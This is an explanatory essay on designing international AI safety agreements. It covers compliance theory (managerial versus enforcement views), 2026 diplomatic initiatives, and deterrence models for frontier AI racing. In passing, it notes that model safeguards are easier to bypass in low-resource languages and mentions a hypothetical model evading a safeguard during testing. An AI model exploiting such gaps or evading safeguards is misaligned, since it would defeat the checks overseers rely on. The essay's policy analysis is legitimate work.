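# Designing international AI safety agreements for states with limited enforcement capacity

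## What states have agreed on AI safety and which of them can enforce it

In an international AI safety agreement, governments promise one another to limit the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The promises under discussion in 2026 include testing these models before release, giving independent evaluators access to them and sharing news of serious incidents. But companies build the models, and they have little reason to act on these promises unless a government can make them. To do that, a state needs enforcement capacity: the laws, officials, skills, money and legal powers to make people and companies on its territory follow a rule.

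Many states that might join an agreement have almost no capacity to enforce rules on AI. They have no AI regulator, nobody who can test a model, and few officials who would know what to look for in a data centre. Treaty scholars disagree about whether such members mainly need help or the threat of penalties. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do.

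### From signature to inspection

A treaty might require developers to let independent evaluators test a frontier model before releasing it. That rule would normally have to pass through five stages in each country before any developer behaved differently.

1. The government signs. A signature usually declares an intention to join, and the state does not yet have to carry the treaty out.
2. The state ratifies. Parliament or cabinet approves the treaty and the government formally notifies the other members. Once the treaty is in force, the state owes them the duty. The developer still owes nobody anything.
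3. Parliament passes a law that puts the duty on developers. The law has to settle which models count, who may test them, what the developer must hand over and what happens if it refuses.
4. The state gives the job to an authority and hires people for it. They must understand a test report well enough to notice a bad one.
5. The authority inspects. Its officials ask for records, test the model or send someone who can, and stop the release or fine the developer if the tests never took place.

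A state without a regulator can sign an AI safety agreement, ratify it and pass a law to implement it fairly easily. Signing and ratifying take diplomats and a vote, and legislators can borrow another country's wording. The state can't enforce the law, however, because nobody there receives the test reports or asks about missing ones. Other members can't tell from the list of ratifications whether a state has a working authority.

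Data protection is the closest precedent for enforcing AI safety rules, because most countries have already tried to regulate it. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), almost all of the 121 economies in one of the bank's databases have a data protection law. When the bank assessed practice in 53 economies in 2025, it found that countries at every income level fell short of the minimum needed to implement and enforce the rules, even where the law itself was sound. Limited funding is part of the reason. Among data protection authorities in low-income countries, 43 percent strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, against 15 percent in high-income countries. Regulators everywhere have a motive to complain about their budgets, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence than either figure alone. An authority that tests frontier models would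 need rarer skills than these offices do, and would probably fare worse.

Rich states also fall short, sometimes at unexpected stages. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites figures from the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, showing that 83 percent of members have a body responsible for the government's own use of AI, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before an agency uses a system. Italy got further. It had the law and the staff, and its data protection regulator fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million. But the company was abroad, and according to the World Bank, Italy has not managed to enforce the fine and the company has not deleted the data.

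A poorer state in that position has less to bargain with. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, and Meta responded that it might leave the Nigerian market. Yet some developing countries have acted quickly under laws they already had. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a company that scanned people's irises for digital identification. In January 2026 the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block the AI assistant Grok, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. It lifted the block five days later, after the developer added safeguards.

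These are cases of enforcement, but fairly easy ones, because an official can see what a service does to people without knowing how it works. To check whether a developer in another country tested its model properly before release, an official needs the developer's records and perhaps the model itself. But the World Bank warns that digital trade agreements increasingly forbid governments from demanding source code and algorithms, which can leave a regulator unable to audit them.

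### Compliance, effectiveness and three kinds of state

Compliance means conduct that matches what the agreement requires, whether or not the agreement caused it. A country where nobody develops frontier models therefore complies with the testing rule without doing anything. Effectiveness is how far the agreement reduces the danger that led states to make it. If a hundred countries with no developers ratified the agreement, all of them would comply, but the danger would be about the same. An agreement can also be effective despite violations. A country whose developers test nine models out of ten is in violation, but the agreement may have achieved a great deal if they would otherwise have tested two. Treaty scholars use the term "depth of cooperation" for how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

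So it matters a good deal which duties fall on which states, and this depends largely on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. It helps to distinguish three roles, though one state can play more than one.

A host state is one with data centres large enough to train frontier AI or run it at scale. Its officials can physically reach the machines, while officials from other governments need its permission. Even a host with no AI regulator can withhold the land, electricity or permit that a data centre needs. In February 2024 an environmental court in Chile revoked part of Google's permit for a $200 million data centre over its use of water in a drought region, and Google later committed to an air-cooled design. The court did not need to know what Google would compute there, but an inspector under an AI agreement would.

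A transit state is one through which traders move AI chips or companies resell computing power. The useful officials in such a state work in customs and company registration. Customs officers can inspect chip shipments, but a firm that rents out computing power over the internet ships nothing for them to inspect.

A user state uses frontier AI that others make and run elsewhere. Most countries are user states, and some will be content to remain so. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises the UN scientific panel's advice that a country can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build its own, and that results depend on data, computing power, skills and institutions whichever it picks. User states know how a model behaves locally, which developers often do not. A model can pass its tests in English, for example, but fail in a language that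 nobody at the developer speaks. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of the same advice, notes that people can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

### What exists in December 2026

No binding global agreement on frontier AI exists. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the World Bank calls the first binding international treaty on the technology. Its signatories include Canada, Japan, Peru, the United States and European countries. They commit to keeping AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each decides how to adapt its national rules. Individual jurisdictions have some binding law on advanced models, such as the cybersecurity duties in the European Union's AI Act. Between September and November 2026, governments and the UN added two joint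 statements and two proposals, none of them binding.

The earliest was the Call for Control, an initiative of Norway and Finland. The President of Finland published the text on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands. First, companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. Second, governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Third, UN members should "explore" creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (how members find out whether others are complying), and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

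Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission were the first to sign the Call. The states included Kenya, South Africa, Moldova and Kazakhstan, as well as Germany, Canada and Singapore, but not the United States or China. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026). The Call does not demand binding international oversight, although some press coverage presented it that way, including *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). A state that signs it takes on no duty that it could later break.

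On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and told the UN General Assembly that states should consider, as one option, "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar reports that Turkey's president made a similar appeal for a common legal framework. A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad principles and creates institutions, as the UN did for climate change, and leaves the detail for later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, an earlier proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would have states first agree on shared objectives and a way of taking decisions, then negotiate specific protocols on the most urgent risks. A state with few officials could join the first part with little effort, but the testing rule would belong in a protocol.

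The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, at a summit hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine states as signatories, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) shows that the "Paris Call" is the same document. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026).

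The Paris signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to accountability for everyone in the field according to their role, and to sharing information about incidents, with rapid alerts. Much of the wording is flexible. For instance, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The firmest commitment is to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This commitment covers the fourth and fifth stages and depends on each state having such an authority. Sierra Leone, by far the poorest of the nine states, made it in the same words as the United Kingdom, and the declaration provides no money or staff to help any state keep it. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they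 get access to markets.

Barbados and the UN then held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants the framework ready within a year, with independent and credible oversight. According to allAfrica, countries would agree on safety measures and test models in similar ways. The framework would also set standards and minimum transparency requirements, have independent bodies evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and provide help to countries that could not manage all this alone.

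Guterres's offer of help addressed the gap that the Paris signatories had left open. He has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. But Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". According to Global Issues, Gill described it as something countries could use to build up their own safety infrastructure.

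The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and the summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also suggested regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, proposed a more immediate measure, which was that a government buying access to a model should have the power, as a condition of sale, to shut off that access in an emergency. This resembles what the Philippines did with Grok, and a user state could do it without any model testers. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline. The next UN dialogue on AI governance is due in New York in May 2027.

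### How large the capacity gap is

Computer security incident response teams, which countries call when hackers break into their systems, give a rough measure of enforcement capacity. According to the World Bank, high-income countries host more than 500 of these teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to FIRST, the main international association of such teams. Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill quoted this as 500 teams against six teams, but the bank's second figure counts countries and excludes teams outside FIRST. Earlier regional figures also suggest a gap. In 2024, 5 of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and 10 of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa had at least one operational team, according to FIRST figures reported by the World Bank (2025).

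Incident teams do not test AI models, so these numbers are at most indirect evidence about the testing rule. They are more relevant to promises to report incidents. A government without such a team may have nobody to notice that an attacker used AI against its tax office, or to receive a warning from another country. Cyberattacks can have national consequences. In 2022, a ransomware attack led Costa Rica to declare a state of emergency.

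The gap extends to the negotiations. According to Guterres, as reported by allAfrica, 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. An older UN analysis, reproduced by the World Bank, found a similar pattern in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN system. Seven countries, all of them rich, had joined every initiative, and 118 countries had joined none. Developing countries also make up only a third of the members of the international committee that writes technical standards for AI. A treaty rule on testing would probably use such standards to define what counts as a test, so officials in user states would have to apply definitions that they had little part in writing.

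## The managerial view that states mostly fail because they cannot comply

In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, both former senior US officials, argued that most treaty violations are not deliberate. They traced most violations to unclear rules or a lack of capacity or time, and concluded that other members should usually respond with help and discussion. They developed the argument in a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). Scholars call this the managerial view because it treats a violation as a problem for the members to manage together.

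### Why governments would keep their promises

Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have shown that states generally comply. International lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that nearly all nations keep nearly all their obligations nearly all of the time, but nobody seems to have supplied the evidence, which would be hard to collect. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the borders it respected against the two it crossed. The rival claim, that states keep their word only when it serves their interests, is no easier to test, because an observer can nearly always find some interest that fits what a state did.

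So they chose between the two assumptions by asking which is more useful for improving compliance. People who assume that states act from self-interest focus on sanctions, which governments rarely use, and overlook the political and institutional work that does most to get treaties carried out.

One reason to expect compliance is that making decisions takes time and effort. Once a government has worked out its position and written it into a rule, few officials want to repeat the analysis each time the rule becomes inconvenient, and ministries run on standing procedures. Opponents of a treaty inside the government usually argue about what it means, because a proposal to break it is much harder to defend. This reasoning assumes that a ministry has procedures to follow, but a government with nobody working on AI has no routine that would lead it to comply.

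Governments have also usually protected their interests before they sign. The US State Department cleared its position on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with nine other departments, agencies and White House bodies before international bargaining began. Weaker states can protect themselves by forming blocs. In the law of the sea negotiations, landlocked and poorly placed countries as different as Switzerland, Uganda and Nepal held a crucial position together. Chayes and Chayes suspect that if violations are widespread, the original bargain did not suit those who have to live under it.

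This argument is weakest for the states that lack enforcement capacity. In a footnote, Chayes and Chayes concede that developing countries have few resources for coordinating ministries and may rely on the judgement of whoever attends the negotiations. Many governments would have the same problem in AI negotiations.

Finally, there is the norm that states must keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes illustrate it with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles. Without the treaty, a Soviet missile defence system would have provoked a matching American move. The same system built in violation of the treaty would have provoked general hostility and endangered other cooperation for years. They also point out that governments would hardly work so hard on the wording of treaties if they thought the words were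 not binding.

### Unclear terms, limited capacity and slow change

Some violations are deliberate. Chayes and Chayes accept that some states joined human rights treaties to please an audience and had little intention of carrying them out. They think such cases are rare, and cite the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty interesting cases where a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of compliance. But the low count could also mean that the United States seldom promised anything inconvenient. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made a similar objection to the whole managerial view, arguing that compliance is high because states choose easy treaties.

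In legal terms, the three common sources of violation are defences that a state can plead when others accuse it. Suppose, for example, that an agreement required every member to report "serious incidents" involving frontier models within two weeks to the secretariat, the permanent staff that runs the agreement between meetings of its members.

**Ambiguity.** Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes settle on a vague phrase because they cannot agree on a clearer one. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand along the edge of the national territory and face outward. The Soviet Union put some up to 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to build the next one about 700 kilometres inland, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

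More detail does not necessarily solve the problem. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests was two or three pages long, while the later START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons was the size of a telephone book. Only a few experts can follow such long texts, and they create their own loopholes.

"Serious incident" would be at least as open to argument as "periphery". The Philippines evidently thought Grok's sexual images were serious enough to block it, but another government might consider them a matter for the police or the platform. Governments might disagree about whether it counts if a developer finds in testing that its model evaded a safeguard but harmed no one. It's also unclear which government should report an incident if a company in one country makes the model and the harm occurs in another, and each could wait for the other in good faith.

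A host state could settle such questions in private, as the Reagan administration did when it wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked every planned test against internal rules and, by all accounts, applied them conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and they often relied on design limits that outsiders could not observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A government that used confidential rules to decide which AI incidents count would face the same distrust, even if it applied them honestly.

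Any government, however poor, can comply with the 1963 test ban by not testing nuclear weapons. Cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent is much harder, because the state needs enforcement capacity to change the behaviour of the power stations and drivers that produce them. Rich states struggle with this too. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had some of the best export controls in the world.

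The most telling example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each year, members had to report their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of these chemicals. Four years after the signing, only about half had reported fully. A group of experts set up by the members found that the great majority of the missing reports were from developing countries, and that most of these countries could not comply without technical help.

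A ministry with no evaluators could violate the incident rule without knowing it. If a gang used a frontier model to imitate officials and empty a state pension fund, the police might record the theft as ordinary fraud, and no one would report it to the secretariat. A state without large data centres could comply with a limit on training frontier models as easily as with the test ban, but a state that hosts them would have to regulate private companies, as with limits on sulphur dioxide.

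Looking at who complies in a single year can mislead, because social and economic change is slow. Many treaties allow for this. START gave the two sides seven years to make their reductions, in three phases. Other treaties begin with very few obligations and add more later. The Vienna Convention obliged its members only to cooperate on matters such as research and information, according to their means. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to halve CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end CFC consumption by the same date. Singapore's proposed framework convention on AI would allow the same sequence.

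Under the incident rule, a government might need three years to pass a law requiring companies to report incidents, and longer to hire people to read the reports. It would be in violation from the day the rule took effect, even if it was moving as fast as its parliament allowed. A transition period would keep it in formal compliance, but developers could release several generations of models in three years, and incidents during that time would still go unreported. A long transition suited the ozone agreement better because its members knew which chemicals they would be phasing out a decade later.

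### The case against sanctions

Few treaties authorise members to punish one another, and according to *The New Sovereignty*, members rarely use the power where they have it. Sanctions are hard to organise, and they hurt the states that impose them as well as the target. A government that retaliates may set off a series of reprisals, or may later need the violator's support on another matter. States are therefore unlikely to impose sanctions over a late report.

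In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes also call the legitimacy of unilateral sanctions "deeply suspect", because only major powers can impose them. Such sanctions tend to work best against countries that are economically vulnerable or politically weak. A state that imposes them alone also acts as both accuser and judge. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, notes the book's related argument that unilateral sanctions fail a basic requirement of law enforcement, that fair procedures should settle the crucial questions.

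This objection would matter a lot in an AI agreement. If the United States and Sierra Leone were both members, Washington could cut off Sierra Leone's access to American chips and models over a missing report. Sierra Leone would have nothing comparable to withhold if an American developer skipped its tests.

Still, the article describes several cases in which pressure worked. Years of appeals to Japan failed, but it joined a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. In the 1970s, American pressure led South Korea and Taiwan to drop plans for facilities that could have produced material for nuclear weapons. In each case, though, the state under pressure could comply as soon as it chose to. A threat would not have helped a ministry that had no way to find out how much CFC its country used.

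### Disclosure, help and persuasion

Instead of sanctions, the managerial view recommends a process that begins with transparency. Members report what they do, and others check the reports as far as they can. This deters some violations, since a government gains less from cheating if others are likely to find out. It also reveals honest failures. When a report is missing or looks wrong, the other members ask for an explanation, and the state practically has to give one.

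The other members' response depends on the state's explanation. If the state blames an unclear rule, they settle its meaning through a dispute procedure or an official interpretation. If it lacks skills or money, they provide technical and financial help. If it needs time, they can agree on a schedule. Throughout, they keep reviewing its reasons and urging it to comply, which Chayes and Chayes call "jawboning". Chayes and Chayes expect this process to separate the many states with a reasonable excuse from the few without one. Once a state has a clear rule, the money and the time, it has to choose between complying and openly defying the agreement.

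Offering help is therefore also a way to find out whether a state's claim of incapacity is true. A government that never intended to report AI incidents could claim for years that it lacked the resources, but that claim is much harder to sustain once it has been offered staff.

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar shows the process applied to a powerful state. Moscow maintained that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States disputed this for years, sometimes at the highest level, without withdrawing from the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar. Persuasion was only part of the reason. Washington had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome.

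Many treaties now have standing procedures for dealing with members that fail to comply. Columbia SIPA's *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* describes highly developed procedures in trade, finance, disarmament and human rights. It reports that those in environmental treaties have become much less harsh and increasingly concentrate on helping members comply. Governments clearly accept such procedures, but this is only weak evidence that the procedures work.

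Persuasion can only work if governments care what other governments think of them. In *The New Sovereignty*, Chayes and Chayes argue that modern states depend on one another so heavily that sovereignty now consists largely in being a member in good standing of the international system, rather than in being free from anyone else's command. In a passage that Crossen quotes, they rank connection to the world and "the political ability to be an actor within it" above any tangible benefit as a reason to comply. Japan's response to the 1989 ban on the ivory trade fits this argument. Japan had the right to opt out but did not, and the head of its Environment Agency said that it wanted "to avoid isolation in the international community". However, other treaty members had hinted that Japan would lose the chance to host their next conference if it opted out, and the United States had hinted at trade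 sanctions, so the motives are hard to separate.

A small user state that wants a say in future AI rules has good reason to protect its standing. A host state whose companies everyone else depends on has less to fear from disapproval. The United States wrecked the law of the sea negotiations, which it had sponsored, after more than ten years of talks. It refused to join the treaty rather than violating it, but the episode suggests that a powerful state can withstand a lot of disapproval.

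### How much violation an agreement can tolerate

On American interstate highways, the average speed is perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and most communities seem content with that. The police aim to keep speeding within bounds, and they rarely stop a driver who is only slightly too fast. Chayes and Chayes think treaties should work the same way. Members need an acceptable level of compliance, high enough to protect the interests that led them to make the treaty.

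The level of compliance that members demand depends on what is at stake. States respond strongly to suspected violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they treat many missing environmental reports as technicalities. The Montreal Protocol was an exception. Members and the secretariat worked hard to get the reports because the agreement depended on the figures in them. In theory, members should spend more on enforcement until the next gain in compliance is no longer worth the cost, but nobody can quantify the gains or the costs, so members have to settle the level politically. They tend to demand more when they fear that the whole agreement might collapse, or when a leading state or a campaign group pushes for a higher standard.

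An AI agreement could probably tolerate late incident reports from forty user states. But if one untested model could cause a catastrophe, the agreement could tolerate almost no violations of a requirement to test models before release, and the patience that the managerial view recommends would be risky. Chayes and Chayes allow for this, since they expect stricter standards where security is at stake and accept coercion in flagrant cases.

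Members can also raise compliance by replacing a rule that nobody can check with one that inspectors can. From 1954, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea with their ballast water. They repeatedly tightened the limits, with modest results, because nobody could measure what a tanker discharged in mid-ocean. In 1978 they instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that oil and ballast water could not mix. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks. Compliance came close to 100 percent even though the tanks were expensive, and the new ships discharged almost no oil.

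### What an AI agreement would contain

On the managerial view, the incident rule should have a definition of "serious incident" with worked examples, kept in an annex that members can change by vote without ratifying the whole treaty again. Several agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, already treat technical matters this way. A small ministry should also be able to ask the secretariat for a binding answer on whether a particular case counts.

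The agreement would also give states with few officials a later start and a lighter version of the duty at first. It would pay the extra costs that compliance imposes on them, as the Montreal Protocol was the first treaty to do on a significant scale. Each year, members would review missing reports and publicly ask for reasons. They would impose no automatic penalties and would jointly pressure a state only once it had run out of excuses. Where possible, they would choose duties that are as easy to check as whether a ship has a ballast tank. An official with no technical training can confirm that a developer has named an incident contact and filed a test report, but not that the tests were any good.

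Since Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can test the general tendency to comply, evidence against the managerial view has to come from particular violations. If they are right, missing reports should be most common where ministries are weakest and definitions vaguest, and should become rarer once members clarify the rule, provide help and allow enough time. The early Montreal figures fit the first half of that prediction. Years of silence from aided states would count against them, as would violations that rose with the profit from violating and had little to do with capacity. None of the three defences would apply to a host state that had a well-staffed regulator, knew an incident met the agreed definition, and still hid it to protect a developer's next release.

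## The enforcement view that demanding agreements need penalties

On the enforcement view, demanding agreements hold only if states lose more than they gain by violating them. Once treaties ask for real sacrifices, deliberate violations become common. For example, a host state might hide an AI incident to protect its developer's next release, and neither a clearer rule nor a training course would fix that. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the argument in their 1996 article. They accept that states mostly keep their treaties, but doubt that this is much evidence about the need for penalties.

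### Why high compliance may prove little

Downs and colleagues explain their doubt with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. Orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals do nothing for the players and mainly enrich the teachers. But an orchestra that rarely rehearses will choose easier music, Haydn rather than Mahler, to avoid embarrassing itself. She can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also knows how hard the pieces were.

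Governments choose their treaties too, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect members to break. So existing treaties are likely to be ones that members can keep without much threat of punishment. High compliance could mean that states will keep any promise, or that they only promise what they would more or less have done anyway.

Separating the two requires measuring a treaty's depth of cooperation, but nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using either practice at the time of signing or the earlier trend as the baseline, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose outsiders now test six in ten models from a country's developers, and the share has been rising by ten percentage points a year. A treaty that requires eight in ten within two years looks fairly deep compared with current practice, but it has no depth compared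 with the trend, which would reach eight in ten anyway.

If penalties were irrelevant, many deep agreements should exist without them. Downs and colleagues reviewed the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945 and found few. The first SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, with an allowance for those the Soviet Union was already building. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. START is harder for them to explain, because it cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent and had no provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system, whose behaviour supplies the baseline for judging the treaty's depth, no longer existed. That is reasonable, but it also lets them set aside one of the best counterexamples to their view.

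The Montreal Protocol is another disputed case. Downs and colleagues class it as shallow, partly because the economist Scott Barrett had written in 1994 that it may not have improved much on what states would have done separately. But in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) credits the treaty with making a huge difference and says that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. Barrett's two assessments of one of the best-studied treaties differ so much that measurements of depth deserve some suspicion.

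*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) reports a more systematic test, in which Downs and two colleagues examined 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify. The remaining ten provided for sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts and agencies. Across all 50, the depth of an agreement and the strength of its enforcement had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

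This is good evidence that governments want penalties in demanding agreements, but weaker evidence that the penalties work. The researchers measured a treaty's depth by how much behaviour had changed since signing, so a treaty could score as deep partly because it had succeeded. Comparing equally deep agreements with and without penalties would be a better test, but Downs points out that states seldom write deep agreements without penalties.

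Downs also answers the observation that treaty members hardly ever impose sanctions. A threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out, so one would expect punishment to be rare whether penalties were useless or worked very well.

### How much punishment a treaty needs

The 1996 article models the link between depth and penalties using two countries that trade with each other. Without a treaty, each charges a tariff of 100 percent. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more if only the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country enforces the treaty by threatening to raise its own tariffs for a fixed number of periods after any violation.

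How well this threat deters a government depends partly on how much it cares about the future. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 percent, so a benefit of 100 in the next period is worth 95 now. Under these assumptions, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even if a single violation ended cooperation for good, the deepest cut the countries could sustain would be 37.19 percent.

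The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions about the value of trade and protection. In other subjects too, deeper treaties need larger punishments, and some are too deep for any threat of withdrawn cooperation to support.

The penalty should also match what the violator gains, regardless of the harm to others. Suppose a developer skips its tests, releases a model three months early and happens to harm nobody. A fine based on damage would be zero, although the developer has gained three months of sales.

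The penalty can also come from outside a court. Downs counts anything that offsets the gain, including a withheld loan, a cancelled transfer of technology or a halt to talks on an unrelated subject. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, use a narrower definition that covers only material consequences, not damage to reputation.

### Violations by states that could have complied

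Downs and colleagues also ask who cheated and why, because selection should distort the record of violations less than it distorts the set of treaties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, the United States could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two of its carriers came closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The treaty left terms such as "naval base" undefined, which helps explain some disputes over Japan's fortifications in the Pacific. Vague terms don't explain the oversized ships, and neither does a lack of technical capacity, since navies that could build such ships could also weigh them.

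Some of the world's best-staffed governments violated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Europe subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States limited sugar imports, and Japan restricted beef and citrus imports, all to protect industries with political influence at home. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT. When members agreed on much deeper trade liberalisation in the 1990s, they also strengthened the penalties. Until then, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling. Under the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it, and retaliation follows automatically if the loser neither changes its policy nor pays compensation.

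Overfishing was partly due to limited capacity, since monitoring catches costs money. But the main violators of the agreements made by eleven fisheries commissions were often rich states that could have afforded the monitoring. They saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others ignored the limits.

Downs and colleagues also reinterpret a favourite example of the managerial school, the requirement for separate ballast tanks on oil tankers. Ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. The new rule was easier to check and also carried a heavier penalty, so the case can't show which of the two did more to improve compliance.

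Downs and colleagues offer these as counterexamples without calling them typical. They concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they see a problem with relying on such changes, because governments don't know how to produce them on demand.

According to the article, governments keep penalties weak because leaders expect to want to cheat one day, for example when a troubled industry demands protection during a recession. They therefore agree to penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough to accept when they have an important reason to cheat. A government that thinks it may one day need to race for more powerful AI has the same reason to resist strong penalties for racing.

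### A worked illustration for AI

The tariff model leaves out most of what is specific to AI, but a simpler version can show why speed matters. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose that a state gains an amount G once by cheating. The other members notice and punish it for T periods, starting in the next one, and each period of punishment costs it L. The discount factor is δ. Cheating doesn't pay if

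G ≤ L · δ(1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the total value, at the moment of cheating, of all future losses. Suppose δ is 0.95 and cheating gains 5L, where L is the loss from one period of punishment. Five periods of punishment then total only 4.3L, which is too little to deter cheating, while six total slightly more than 5L, which is enough. Endless punishment would total 19L.

If δ is 0.5, the losses are L/2, L/4, L/8 and so on, and they never add up to more than L. A state that gains more than L by cheating will cheat however long the punishment lasts.

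Even a far-sighted government might discount this steeply if it thinks there is an even chance each period that the leader in AI will get too far ahead to be punished. A penalty due two periods from now would then have only one chance in four of mattering. Fast AI progress can also raise G, because a short lead is worth more when it can turn into a long one. On these assumptions, making penalties longer in response to fast progress achieves almost nothing, so members have to make them larger or earlier.

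Slow detection weakens deterrence even for a patient government. Consider the case where a cheater gains G in every period until the others notice, and the punishment then lasts forever. If the government's discount factor is 0.95 and detection takes one period, the punishment can deter cheating for gains of up to 19L per period. If detection takes four periods, the limit falls to about 4.4L, so the punishment no longer deters cheating for the gain of 5L in the first example.

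The periods between reviews may have to be short. Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If members met once a year to review violations, a state could cheat soon after one meeting and erase a lead of that size before the next.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a more elaborate model, in which two rival powers pause frontier development while their stocks of chips keep growing. More chips let a cheater advance faster, so the other side has less time to respond. In the baseline scenario, a country that starts six months behind and cheats at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Waiting a year before cheating shortens this to 8.6 months, and waiting two years shortens it to 5.7.

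In this model, the other side punishes a violation by resuming the race. To make that threat effective in a shorter time, both countries have to pay for more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months.

The threat can work even if detection isn't very likely. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of catching the cheater in time makes cheating no better than complying. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, which is little reassurance if one success could be catastrophic.

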